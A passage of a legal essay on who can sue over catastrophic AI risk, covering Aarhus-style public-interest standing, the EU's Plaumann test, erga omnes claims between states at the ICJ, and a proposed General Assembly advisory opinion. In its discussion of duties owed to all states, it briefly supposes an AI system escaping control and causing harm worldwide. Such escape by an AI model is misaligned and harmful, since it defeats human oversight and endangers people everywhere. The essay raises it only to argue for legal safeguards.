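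Individuals have no comparable procedure against China. They can write to the UN's special rapporteurs, independent experts who may raise concerns with any government, even one that has not accepted a complaints procedure. The rapporteurs can ask China what it is doing about the danger and publish its answer, but they cannot rule on the complaint.

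## Aarhus-style public-interest standing as a model for technological risk

The 1998 Aarhus Convention lets people and organisations enforce environmental law in national courts without proving that they are victims. It has 48 parties, including the European Union but not the United States or China. The Strasbourg Court drew on it when allowing associations to sue over climate change.

### Who is "concerned"

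Article 2(5) of the Aarhus Convention (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making*, 2005) defines "the public concerned" as people affected or likely to be affected by an environmental decision, or with an interest in it. Organisations that promote environmental protection and meet national requirements "shall be deemed to have an interest". They do not need members who live near the site.

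Article 9 then gives two main rights to go to court or a similar body.

| | Article 9(2) | Article 9(3) |
|---|---|---|
| What claimants can challenge | Permits for listed activities, such as refineries and nuclear power stations, and for others with significant environmental effects | Acts and omissions of authorities or private persons that break national law relating to the environment |
| Who may sue | Members of the public concerned who have a sufficient interest or, in some countries, claim that the decision impairs a right of theirs | Members of the public who meet the criteria in national law, if there are any |
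| Environmental organisations | Satisfy either condition automatically | Must meet the national criteria |

Under Article 9(4), both procedures must be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive, and must offer injunctions where appropriate.

The Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee examines complaints that a party has broken the treaty, and organisations can complain in their own name. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects its findings, several of which concern dangers that may never materialise. In a case about a Czech nuclear power station, the Committee held that people can count as concerned even if the risk of an accident is very small. It considered how bad an accident would be, who lived within range and what those people feared. In a British case, it added that statistics must not be the only measure. It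 also counted people in Portugal as concerned by a decision to keep open a Spanish nuclear plant 100 kilometres from the border.

The neighbours of Swiss nuclear plants lost in Strasbourg because they could not prove a serious, specific and imminent danger to themselves. The Aarhus test is easier to meet because it requires a stake in the decision, which a person can have even if the decision violates none of her rights. Article 9(3) does not require imminent harm either. When Poland argued that people could sue for environmental damage instead of challenging a forest management plan, the Committee answered that they must be able to challenge any breach of environmental law, whether or not damage is imminent.

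States may still limit who can sue. The Committee said in a Belgian case that states need not allow an *actio popularis*, but that their criteria must not exclude all or almost all environmental organisations. Sweden may require an association to have 100 members, since a smaller one can qualify by showing public support. Germany went too far by excluding every organisation that did not offer open membership with full voting rights.

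The more important limit is that Article 9(3) requires a claimant to identify a law that someone has broken, and the treaty does not cover parliaments when they legislate. An Aarhus claim only enforces the law a country already has, so the Swiss association could not have used one to show, as it did in Strasbourg, that Switzerland's climate legislation was inadequate.

### The Plaumann test

The European Union joined the Aarhus Convention but kept a much stricter rule for its own courts. Under the EU treaties, a person challenging an EU decision addressed to someone else must usually show that it is of direct and individual concern to her. In *Plaumann*, a 1963 case about import duties on clementines, the Court of Justice held that a decision concerns people individually only if it affects them "by reason of certain attributes peculiar to them" or because of a situation that sets them apart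 from everyone else. UK Human Rights Blog's *The biter bit* (2017) concludes that this test makes it almost impossible for an organisation to complain that an environmental measure is unlawful.

Under this test, the more people a decision endangers, the harder it is for any of them to challenge it. This conflicts with Letsas's view that the number of other people affected is irrelevant.

ClientEarth took the issue to the Compliance Committee in 2008 (case C/2008/32). According to its paper *The EU in violation of the access to justice provisions* (2016), it argued that no environmental organisation had ever got the EU courts to accept such a challenge, except in disputes about access to information. The EU replied that people could sue in a national court and ask it to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. In 2011 the Committee found that this did not make up for the *Plaumann* test,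 and warned that the EU would be in breach if its courts did not change their approach. They did not, and the Committee found a breach in March 2017. It also rejected the EU's procedure for asking an institution to review its own act as a substitute, because only organisations could use it, and only for measures addressed to particular persons.

The EU Court of Justice has kept the *Plaumann* test, holding that the EU treaties rank above the Aarhus Convention. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* describes how, at a meeting in 2017, the EU's political institutions wanted the convention's parties to "take note of" the findings instead of endorsing them, and the parties could not agree. The EU widened the review procedure in 2021, and the parties then endorsed the findings. Organisations can now request review of general measures, such as the approval of a pesticide ingredient.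 Since 2023, other people have also been able to request review if they show that a measure impairs their rights more directly than the public's, or if 4,000 people from at least five countries support the request.

The reformed procedure still excludes acts without legal effects, which the Committee had said the EU could not leave out. The Council of the EU was therefore too generous when it said the reform addressed all of the Committee's concerns. The institution that made a decision still reviews it first, and none of the requests made before the reform persuaded the European Commission to change or withdraw anything. An organisation can challenge the Commission's reply in court, but the judges rule on the reply, not the original decision.

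### A product that singled out nobody

The Court of Justice has been much more demanding with national courts. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. The German authorities ordered Volkswagen to remove the software. Its replacement ran the exhaust system at full effect only above 15°C, although the average temperature in Germany in 2018 was 10.4°C. The authorities approved the replacement in June 2016, and Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental association, sued.

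German law seemed to let no one bring the case. Claimants normally had to show that a decision impaired their own rights, and the ban on such software gave no individual any rights. A special statute let approved associations sue without showing this, but it covered "projects" such as building works, not products such as cars.

In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe (Reception des vehicules a moteur)* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Germany could not exclude the association. National criteria may determine who can sue, but they may not remove whole categories of environmental law from challenge. The ban counted as environmental law because its purpose was cleaner air, even though the EU had adopted it under its internal market powers. If a national court could not interpret German law to let the association sue, it had to set aside the rule preventing it. That duty came from the right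 to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because Article 9(3) does not have direct effect in EU law.

The ruling is the closest precedent for a case about AI, because it let an organisation challenge an authority's approval of software without naming anyone the software had hurt. But it depended on a clear prohibition and an official approval, and few countries have either for advanced AI models.

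### Genetically modified organisms

The parties to the Aarhus Convention have extended it to a disputed technology once before. Under the 1998 text, states had to let the public take part in decisions on releasing genetically modified organisms only "to the extent feasible and appropriate". In May 2005 the parties agreed on an amendment with firmer duties, covering both the release and sale of these organisms.

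The amendment took effect on 20 April 2025, almost twenty years after the parties adopted it, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2025). The Biosafety Clearing-House reports that Ukraine's ratification was the last one needed. The United Nations lists 33 parties to the amendment, which binds only them.

André Brun could not show the Human Rights Committee that modified maize was about to harm him. Under the Aarhus amendment on genetically modified organisms, someone like him does not have to show this to comment on a proposed crop trial. The amendment gives the public a say before the decision but does not create a separate right to sue, so a court challenge would still depend mainly on Article 9(3) and national law. It shows that states can bring a technology under the treaty before scientists agree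 about its dangers, but also that a similar amendment on AI might come far too late.

### Whether AI belongs to the environment

The Aarhus Convention defines environmental information but not the environment itself. The definition lists air, water, soil, land, landscape and biological diversity, along with factors that affect them, such as energy, noise and radiation. It covers human health and safety only to the extent that those elements, or something acting through them, may affect people.

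A data centre can easily fall within this definition. The treaty's list of activities includes combustion plants with a heat input of 50 megawatts or more, which would cover a large gas-fired power plant built to supply one. Other data centres may qualify because they make significant noise or significantly affect water or land. An association could therefore challenge a permit, and a win might delay the training of a new model. But the judges would be deciding about turbines and cooling water, so a company that corrected those problems could still train the model there, however dangerous it was.

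Training and releasing an AI model hardly fit the definition. Training uses a great deal of electricity, but a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers does no harm through air, water or soil. An engineered disease spreads through the living world, so a claimant could argue that a model that helps people make one threatens the environment. That argument would cover only some AI catastrophes and would stretch the definition even for those.

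An association would have a better chance of persuading a court of a narrower claim, that the EU AI Act's requirement for developers of general-purpose models to document energy use is environmental law. The Committee interprets "law relating to the environment" broadly and has applied it to rules on trade in endangered species, and the Act names environmental protection among its aims. The association would struggle to make the same argument about the Act's rules on loss of human control.

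### What AI law offers instead

The AI Act has a complaint procedure that does not require a victim. Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* quotes the article from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, although the Act phases in the duties that people might complain about.

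The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not require it to act on them or give the complainant a right to go to court if it does nothing. The Aarhus Committee has found, in British and Danish cases, that a right to ask an authority to act is not the same as a right to challenge what it does. By that standard, Article 85 provides much less than Article 9(3) requires.

It is also aimed at the wrong authority for catastrophic risk. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission has an online tool for complaints to the AI Office, which may pass them to a national authority if the complainant agrees. If the Office decided not to act, an association would have to challenge that decision in the EU courts and meet the *Plaumann* test. The wider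 review procedure would not help because it covers only breaches of environmental law.

Article 110 comes closer to the Aarhus model. It adds the AI Act to the laws that organisations can enforce under a 2020 directive on representative actions for consumers, as SpringLex's *Article 110 Amendment to Directive (EU) 2020/1828* sets out. Organisations designated by a member state can sue a business whose infringement harms or may harm consumers' collective interests, and they can obtain an injunction without proving that any consumer has suffered a loss. This article, too, was due to apply from August 2026.

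A consumer organisation could try to use Article 110 against a developer that released a model without properly assessing systemic risks. The developer would reply that the directive protects people as consumers, not humanity as a whole. Its stronger argument would be that the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties. Representative actions also could not establish that a government had failed to regulate, because they are brought against businesses.

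The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which governments began signing in September 2024, requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, and to let people complain to a competent authority. But these provisions cover people whose rights AI has already affected, so they raise the same problem of identifying a victim before any harm has occurred. The treaty creates no court or committee to hear individuals. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and binds only states that ratify it, not those that have only signed.

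### What a standing clause would have to contain

A parliament could copy the Aarhus approach without waiting for a treaty. The core of a clause might be one sentence: an approved organisation may challenge any act or omission of a developer or public authority that breaches this law, without showing that the breach has harmed or will soon harm anyone. It would need several things around it to work:

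1. **Duties to enforce.** The law must require something definite, such as a safety assessment before release, or a regulator's decision on whether a model may go ahead. Without this, the organisation would have standing but no case.
2. **Fair criteria for organisations.** The Committee requires criteria to be clear, consistent with wide access to justice and not too burdensome. Germany asks for at least three years of activity, which would exclude groups formed to deal with a new danger, so an AI law might accept proven expertise instead.
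3. **Coverage of models in private use.** After *Deutsche Umwelthilfe*, a clause should not depend on whether the subject is a project or a product. It should also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells.
4. **Early review.** The Committee has held that access to a court only after construction has begun is too late. For a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) a company intends to publish, the equivalent moment is before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.
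5. **Affordable cases and injunctions.** An organisation that risks paying a large developer's legal costs may never sue.
6. **Access for foreigners.** Aarhus forbids discrimination by citizenship or residence. A similar rule would let a Portuguese organisation sue in a British court over a British developer, which the Strasbourg Court's approach to jurisdiction does not guarantee.

Such a clause would avoid most of the difficulties that defeat claimants who have to prove that an AI catastrophe threatens them personally. The court would decide whether a company had carried out a required test, which is much easier than deciding how likely the catastrophe is.

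### Floods, capture and secrecy

The German court that referred the Volkswagen case suggested that states might need to shield some decisions from challenge because authorities approve so many products. The EU Court of Justice replied that the Aarhus Convention does not limit challenges to the most serious decisions, and that one approval can affect a large number of cars.

Under the EU's review procedure, the Commission received 48 requests for internal review between 2007 and the 2021 reform, and 69 between December 2021 and July 2025. The rate rose from between three and four a year to about 19, which is a large increase but manageable for an institution that makes decisions for 27 countries. Court cases take more work than internal reviews. A law confined to the most capable models would produce few decisions to challenge, because few companies build them. If it covered every chatbot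 and recruitment tool, the objection about workload would be much stronger.

Capture by interest groups is a more serious worry. A developer could fund an organisation to delay a rival's model, or an organisation opposed to all AI could sue over every minor fault. Even a claim that fails can delay a release by months if a judge suspends it while the case is heard. Rules on independence and published accounts would exclude some of these claimants, and judges can refuse an injunction when the alleged breach is trivial. An organisation with bad motives also wins only if someone has broken the law, and the public benefits from that ruling. None of this prevents well-funded groups from choosing which breaches reach a court. But a regulator can also be captured, and a right to sue gives outsiders a way to challenge it.

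Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Authorities may withhold environmental information to protect national defence, public security, trade secrets or intellectual property. Under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, they must interpret these exceptions narrowly and release any information that can be separated from the secret part. They must also disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment, even if it is commercially confidential. An AI law could apply the same disclosure rule to reports of dangerous incidents.

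That would not be enough when the evidence is dangerous, such as test results showing how a model helped design a pathogen. A judge could examine such material in private, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing for the organisation, though the organisation would have to trust a lawyer who could not tell it everything. Organisations probably still could not bring cases about military systems, since Aarhus lets states decide case by case to exempt defence projects from public participation, and the AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

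## Claims between states and advisory opinions as substitutes

A state can bring a case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court in The Hague that settles disputes between states, without being a victim itself. On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled for The Gambia in a case about crimes that Myanmar had committed against people who were not Gambians. The ICJ can also answer legal questions from the UN General Assembly.

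### From South West Africa to Myanmar

In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice for imposing apartheid on South West Africa, now Namibia, which it governed under a League of Nations mandate. Neither country claimed that this had harmed it or its citizens. In 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case for South Africa. The majority held that South Africa had owed its duties concerning the inhabitants to the League, not to individual members. It added that international law did not recognise an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest.

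The ICJ began to change its position four years later, in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a bankrupt Canadian company, and lost because only Canada could claim for the company. But the judges remarked that a state owes some duties to the international community as a whole, and that every state has a legal interest in them. Their examples included the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. Lawyers call these duties obligations *erga omnes*, "towards all". *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2026) distinguishes them from obligations *erga omnes partes*, which a state owes to all the other parties to a treaty.

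The remark did not affect the result in 1970, and the judges did not explain whether a legal interest was enough to let a state sue. The ICJ addressed that question for the UN Convention against Torture in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of mass torture, was living in Senegal, which had neither prosecuted nor extradited him, although the convention required it to do one or the other. The ICJ held that any party to the convention could complain, so Belgium did not have to show a special interest. A special court in Senegal convicted Habré in 2016.

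The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in November 2019 over the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya. Myanmar (2021) objected that the treaty excluded an *actio popularis*, and that an uninjured state could in any case sue only if the specially affected states did not. Bangladesh, where hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled, was the obvious specially affected state, but it had not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction under the treaty. In July 2022 the court rejected Myanmar's objections by 15 votes to one, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). It held that any party to the treaty, "without distinction", may invoke another party's responsibility.

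Judge Xue Hanqin dissented, as she had in the Senegal case. In her view, a state can have an interest in others obeying a treaty without having a right to sue them. That distinction is somewhat persuasive, since governments often care about rules they cannot enforce. But a state that commits genocide usually does so against its own population, so if only injured states could sue, often no state could bring a claim.

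In November 2026 the ICJ found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports that the judges put the number of Rohingya killed at about 10,000. Myanmar must let the survivors return and must compensate them, while The Gambia, which brought the case, receives nothing for itself. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), this was the first time the ICJ had ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured.

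### Consent, a dispute and a duty owed to all

An uninjured state still has to meet three conditions:

1. **Consent.** Both states must have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, either in a general declaration or through a clause in the treaty at issue. The Genocide Convention and the Convention against Torture contain such clauses, which helps to explain why most of these cases rely on one or the other.
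2. **A dispute.** The two states must already disagree about whether the respondent is meeting a legal duty.
3. **A duty owed to all.** The respondent must owe the duty to every state, or to every party to a treaty that includes the applicant.

Governments often contest the first condition. In September 2026 Germany asked the judges to dismiss Nicaragua's claim that Germany had facilitated genocide in Gaza by supporting Israel, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction (AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026)).

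The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note in October 2019, a month before suing, and Myanmar did not reply. Myanmar then argued that there was no dispute, because a dispute requires each government to know that the other opposes its view. The Gambia answered that this requirement would let a state block any case by staying silent. The ICJ (2022) found that a dispute existed, relying on the note and on speeches that both governments had made at the UN.

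### A case about nuclear disarmament

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, failed on the second condition. In April 2014 it filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they were breaking a duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. For five of them, that duty comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and the other six cases went no further.

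In *Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom* (2016), the judges divided eight to eight, and the president's casting vote ended the case. The majority held that a dispute exists only if the respondent knew, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant opposed its conduct. Two months before suing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations. Britain had not attended, and the statement did not say what Britain had done wrong. The majority accepted that the islanders' history gave them special reasons for concern, but held that this did not establish a dispute.

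The Marshall Islands could have avoided this result by writing to Britain about its claim before suing. The dissenting judges thought the majority's approach too formal, since Britain plainly disagreed with the claim once it had read it. But the Marshall Islands could not write the letter and sue again, because in 2017 Britain changed its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. The declaration now excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the four other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also take part, and it requires six months' written notice of any claim.

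The case concerned a danger that, like catastrophic AI risk, threatened everyone and had not yet materialised. The judges never asked whether the danger was imminent or who would suffer from it. Dutch citizens who complained to the Human Rights Committee about nuclear weapons had failed on those questions. A state that satisfies the procedural conditions can therefore get a ruling on a shared future danger without proving that it is a victim. The duty to negotiate suited such a claim because a government can break it before anyone is hurt.

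### One European state against another

Consent is much simpler under Article 33 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because every member state accepts the Strasbourg Court's jurisdiction over complaints by the others when it joins. In 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained about torture and other abuses under the military government in Greece, although the victims were not their own citizens. Greece left the Council of Europe in 1969, after the European Commission of Human Rights found violations.

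A state may also challenge a law as such, which an individual usually cannot do. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the Strasbourg Court said that the Convention creates objective duties that the member states enforce collectively, and that the mere existence of a law could breach them if the law was clear and precise enough for the breach to be immediately apparent. An absence of law is harder to challenge in this way, because a judge has to decide what the missing rules should have contained.

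France could therefore complain that Britain fails to protect people in Britain from dangerous AI, without naming any of them. The rule that an applicant must first use national remedies would probably not apply to a complaint about the general state of the law. But France would still have to show a real and imminent risk to life, or a serious enough threat under Article 8. It also could not rely on the danger to people in France, who under *Duarte Agostinho* are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

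The greatest obstacle is political. Governments have brought only a few dozen such cases since the 1950s, mostly about armed conflicts, occupied territory and the treatment of minorities. An ally would probably see a lawsuit as a hostile act, and a government that demanded strict control of AI companies abroad would invite questions about how it controls its own.

### Advisory opinions

South West Africa also shows that a request for an advisory opinion can succeed where a lawsuit has failed. After the 1966 ruling, the General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate. The Security Council then asked the ICJ about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in the territory. In 1971 the court answered that this presence was illegal, without having to decide whether Ethiopia or Liberia had an interest in the matter.

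Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly and the Security Council ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question (ICJ, 2024). Other UN bodies and specialised agencies may ask if the Assembly has authorised them, but only about questions that arise within their activities. No state, individual or other organisation can ask. An opinion is not binding, although it carries "legal authority and moral weight" (UN News, *General Assembly votes to seek World Court’s opinion*, 2023).

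The Inter-American Court gave its environmental and climate opinions at the request of governments. The Committee of Ministers may request an opinion from the European Court of Human Rights, but not on the content or scope of Convention rights, so it could not ask whether a state's failure to act on catastrophic AI risk breaches those rights. Under a separate protocol, the highest courts of participating states, including France, may ask about those rights, but only in a case they are already hearing.

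### The two nuclear questions of 1996

In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the ICJ whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given their effects on health and the environment. In July 1996 the judges voted eleven to three not to answer. They agreed that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them, but those effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is lawful, so the question of legality fell outside the WHO's work. States give each agency limited functions, and questions about the use of force and the regulation of arms belong to the UN itself.

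In December 1994, the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Several governments objected that the question was vague, abstract and political, and that an answer might harm disarmament talks. The ICJ replied that a legal question can have political aspects and need not concern an actual dispute. It answered the question on the same day that it refused the WHO's request for an opinion.

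The judges told the Assembly that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but they could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. That part of the opinion passed only on the president's casting vote. The judges were unanimous that states must pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands tried to enforce that duty twenty years later.

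### The climate opinion and who may invoke it

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, led the campaign for an advisory opinion on climate change together with 17 other countries, including Germany, Bangladesh and Singapore. The General Assembly adopted the request by consensus in March 2023, asking what states must do to protect the climate and what the legal consequences are if they fail. According to *The ICJ acts on climate change*, 96 states and 11 international organisations took part in the hearings.

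The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. They said that all states have a common interest in the atmosphere and the high seas, so the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm through greenhouse gas emissions is owed to all states (*erga omnes*). States also owe their duties under the main climate treaties to all the other parties.

Any state may therefore invoke another's responsibility for breaking these duties, but the remedies it can seek depend on whether it has been injured. As Jackson and Paddeu explain, an uninjured state cannot claim reparation for itself, but it can demand that the other state stop the breach, guarantee not to repeat it, and make reparation to those it harmed. The ICJ's 2026 order against Myanmar shows that this last remedy is available in practice.

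Before this opinion, the ICJ had confirmed such standing only for breaches of treaties, as Chen (2026) points out. A commentary for the NUS Centre for International Law calls the opinion a significant departure from earlier case law and notes that the judges devoted only "five terse paragraphs" to the issue. This brevity is a weakness, because they did not explain how to recognise other duties of this kind. But the principle follows quite naturally from *Barcelona Traction*, which did not limit it to treaties. Judge Yusuf objected instead that the ICJ had not said whether countries such as small island states count as injured.

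In May 2026 Vanuatu returned to the General Assembly with a resolution on carrying out the opinion. UN experts had raised concerns about attempts to block any discussion of it, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 20 May. Le Moli (2026), in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*, reports that it called on all states to comply with the opinion, which it described as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". The resolution does not make the opinion binding, but it makes the opinion harder for a government to dismiss as the view of fifteen judges. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* expects it to serve as a reference point in future climate litigation.

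### Which duty a state could invoke over AI

The Genocide Convention, which gave The Gambia standing, would not apply to most AI catastrophes, because genocide requires intent to destroy a group. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Duty | Where a state could complain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To prevent serious harm to other states (customary law) | ICJ | The United States and China do not accept its general jurisdiction |
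| To protect life (International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights) | Human Rights Committee | The procedure ends without a ruling |
| To protect life (European Convention) | Strasbourg Court | Covers only member states and people within their jurisdiction |
| To stop anyone developing biological weapons (Biological Weapons Convention) | UN Security Council | The five permanent members have a veto |

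The customary duty is the most promising in substance. In 1949 the ICJ said that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states, a principle that covers more than pollution. This duty of diligence requires a state to take the precautions it reasonably can, and a state can breach part of it before any harm occurs. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the environmental effects, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. By analogy, a state might break the law if it let a company build an AI system that could cause a disaster abroad and did not require anyone to assess the risk.

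It is less certain that states owe this duty to everyone where AI is concerned. The climate opinion relied on shared parts of the environment, and an AI model in a company's data centre is not one of them. The best argument that the duty is owed to everyone is that a state cannot perform it towards one country at a time. If a system could escape control and cause harm anywhere, a government that contains it also protects every other country. Jackson and Paddeu list this feature, along with the importance of the rights at stake, among the factors that have led judges to treat a duty as owed to all. The argument is weaker for AI because the climate duty had decades of treaties behind it, and a duty on AI does not.

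Some states might not need the argument because they could sue as injured states. If an intrusion like those of 2026 seriously damaged another country's public services, that country could sue the developer's state for failing to take reasonable precautions. A state that used AI to interfere in another's affairs might also breach the duty to respect sovereignty, whose relation to AI is the subject of EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026). But states could normally bring either claim only after the harm had occurred.

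### Which states could bring the case, and against whom

Britain is the most realistic target among the states with leading AI developers, because it accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Its declaration excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, so Vanuatu and The Gambia could not sue under it. Germany or the Netherlands could, but they would have to give Britain six months' notice, and Britain has reserved the right to change its declaration with immediate effect. It could therefore exclude disputes about AI before the case began, much as it excluded disputes about nuclear weapons after 2016.

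The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has none in force. The United States does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, but it does let other states complain through a little-known procedure under Article 41 of the Covenant. Germany, which has also accepted this procedure, could argue that the United States is failing to protect the lives of people in America from AI, and it would not have to be a victim or name one. However, the Committee can only try to broker a settlement, and if that fails, it reports the facts without deciding who is right. States have shown almost no interest in the procedure.

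One advantage of a case at the ICJ is that the court can issue binding orders long before it decides the case. The Gambia's case against Myanmar took seven years, but about ten weeks after it began, the court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence. The court issues such orders only when there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to the rights at stake, so a state seeking one over a feared AI catastrophe would have the same difficulty showing imminence as individuals do. States may also disobey these orders. *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, by the UN's investigators on Myanmar (IIMM), records that Myanmar violated the order to preserve evidence.

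### A question about AI for the General Assembly

An advisory opinion would avoid the problem of consent, and no state could veto a request for one in the General Assembly. The Assembly does not appear to have asked the ICJ about AI. It has passed resolutions on AI, including one on military uses that mentions the risks of an arms race, miscalculation and escalation (UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*). Proposals at the UN have focused on new institutions. In 2023 the secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed calls for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (remarks reproduced in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*). He said that the Charter gave the UN a clear mandate to reduce long-term global risks, and that AI was one of them.

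A request modelled on Vanuatu's might cover what states must do under existing international law to prevent advanced AI developed within their jurisdiction from causing mass death or comparable irreversible harm, and the legal consequences if they fail. The Assembly would have to make the request itself, because a specialised agency that deals with telecommunications or health would risk the same refusal the WHO received in 1996.

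The ICJ would probably answer a request from the UN General Assembly for an advisory opinion, since it has never refused the Assembly one. It can decline a request that gets around a state's refusal to let judges settle a particular dispute, but a general question that names no country should not raise that problem.

Judges could give an advisory opinion on AI risk without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. They could say what a state must do once it has good reason to think that a system might be dangerous, such as assess the risk, share information and supervise the developer. This would address the objection that the facts are too uncertain for an opinion. When Vanuatu introduced its request for an opinion on climate change, it told the UN General Assembly that the science was settled, which nobody can say about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

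A more serious objection is that an advisory opinion from the ICJ could make things worse. AI has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement, so the judges would have to work mainly from general principles. Their opinion might be too vague to use, or might find that states have very wide discretion, and governments that oppose regulation would then cite it for years. This is a good reason to ask a narrower question about the duty to assess and disclose risks, on which the ICJ already has case law.

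The states with the most powerful AI companies could also ignore the opinion. They might be less willing to ignore it if they had helped to draft the question, but they would probably insist on a weaker question in return. Advisory opinions are also slow. The climate opinion came two years and four months after the request, and Vanuatu had campaigned for years before that. The nuclear opinion took about nineteen months.

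Even so, an advisory opinion from the ICJ could help claimants in other courts. An association asking the European Court of Human Rights to make an exception for AI like the one for climate change currently has little international law to cite. If the ICJ clearly stated that states owe one another a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, the association could cite that, although the opinion would not make anyone a victim under the European Convention.
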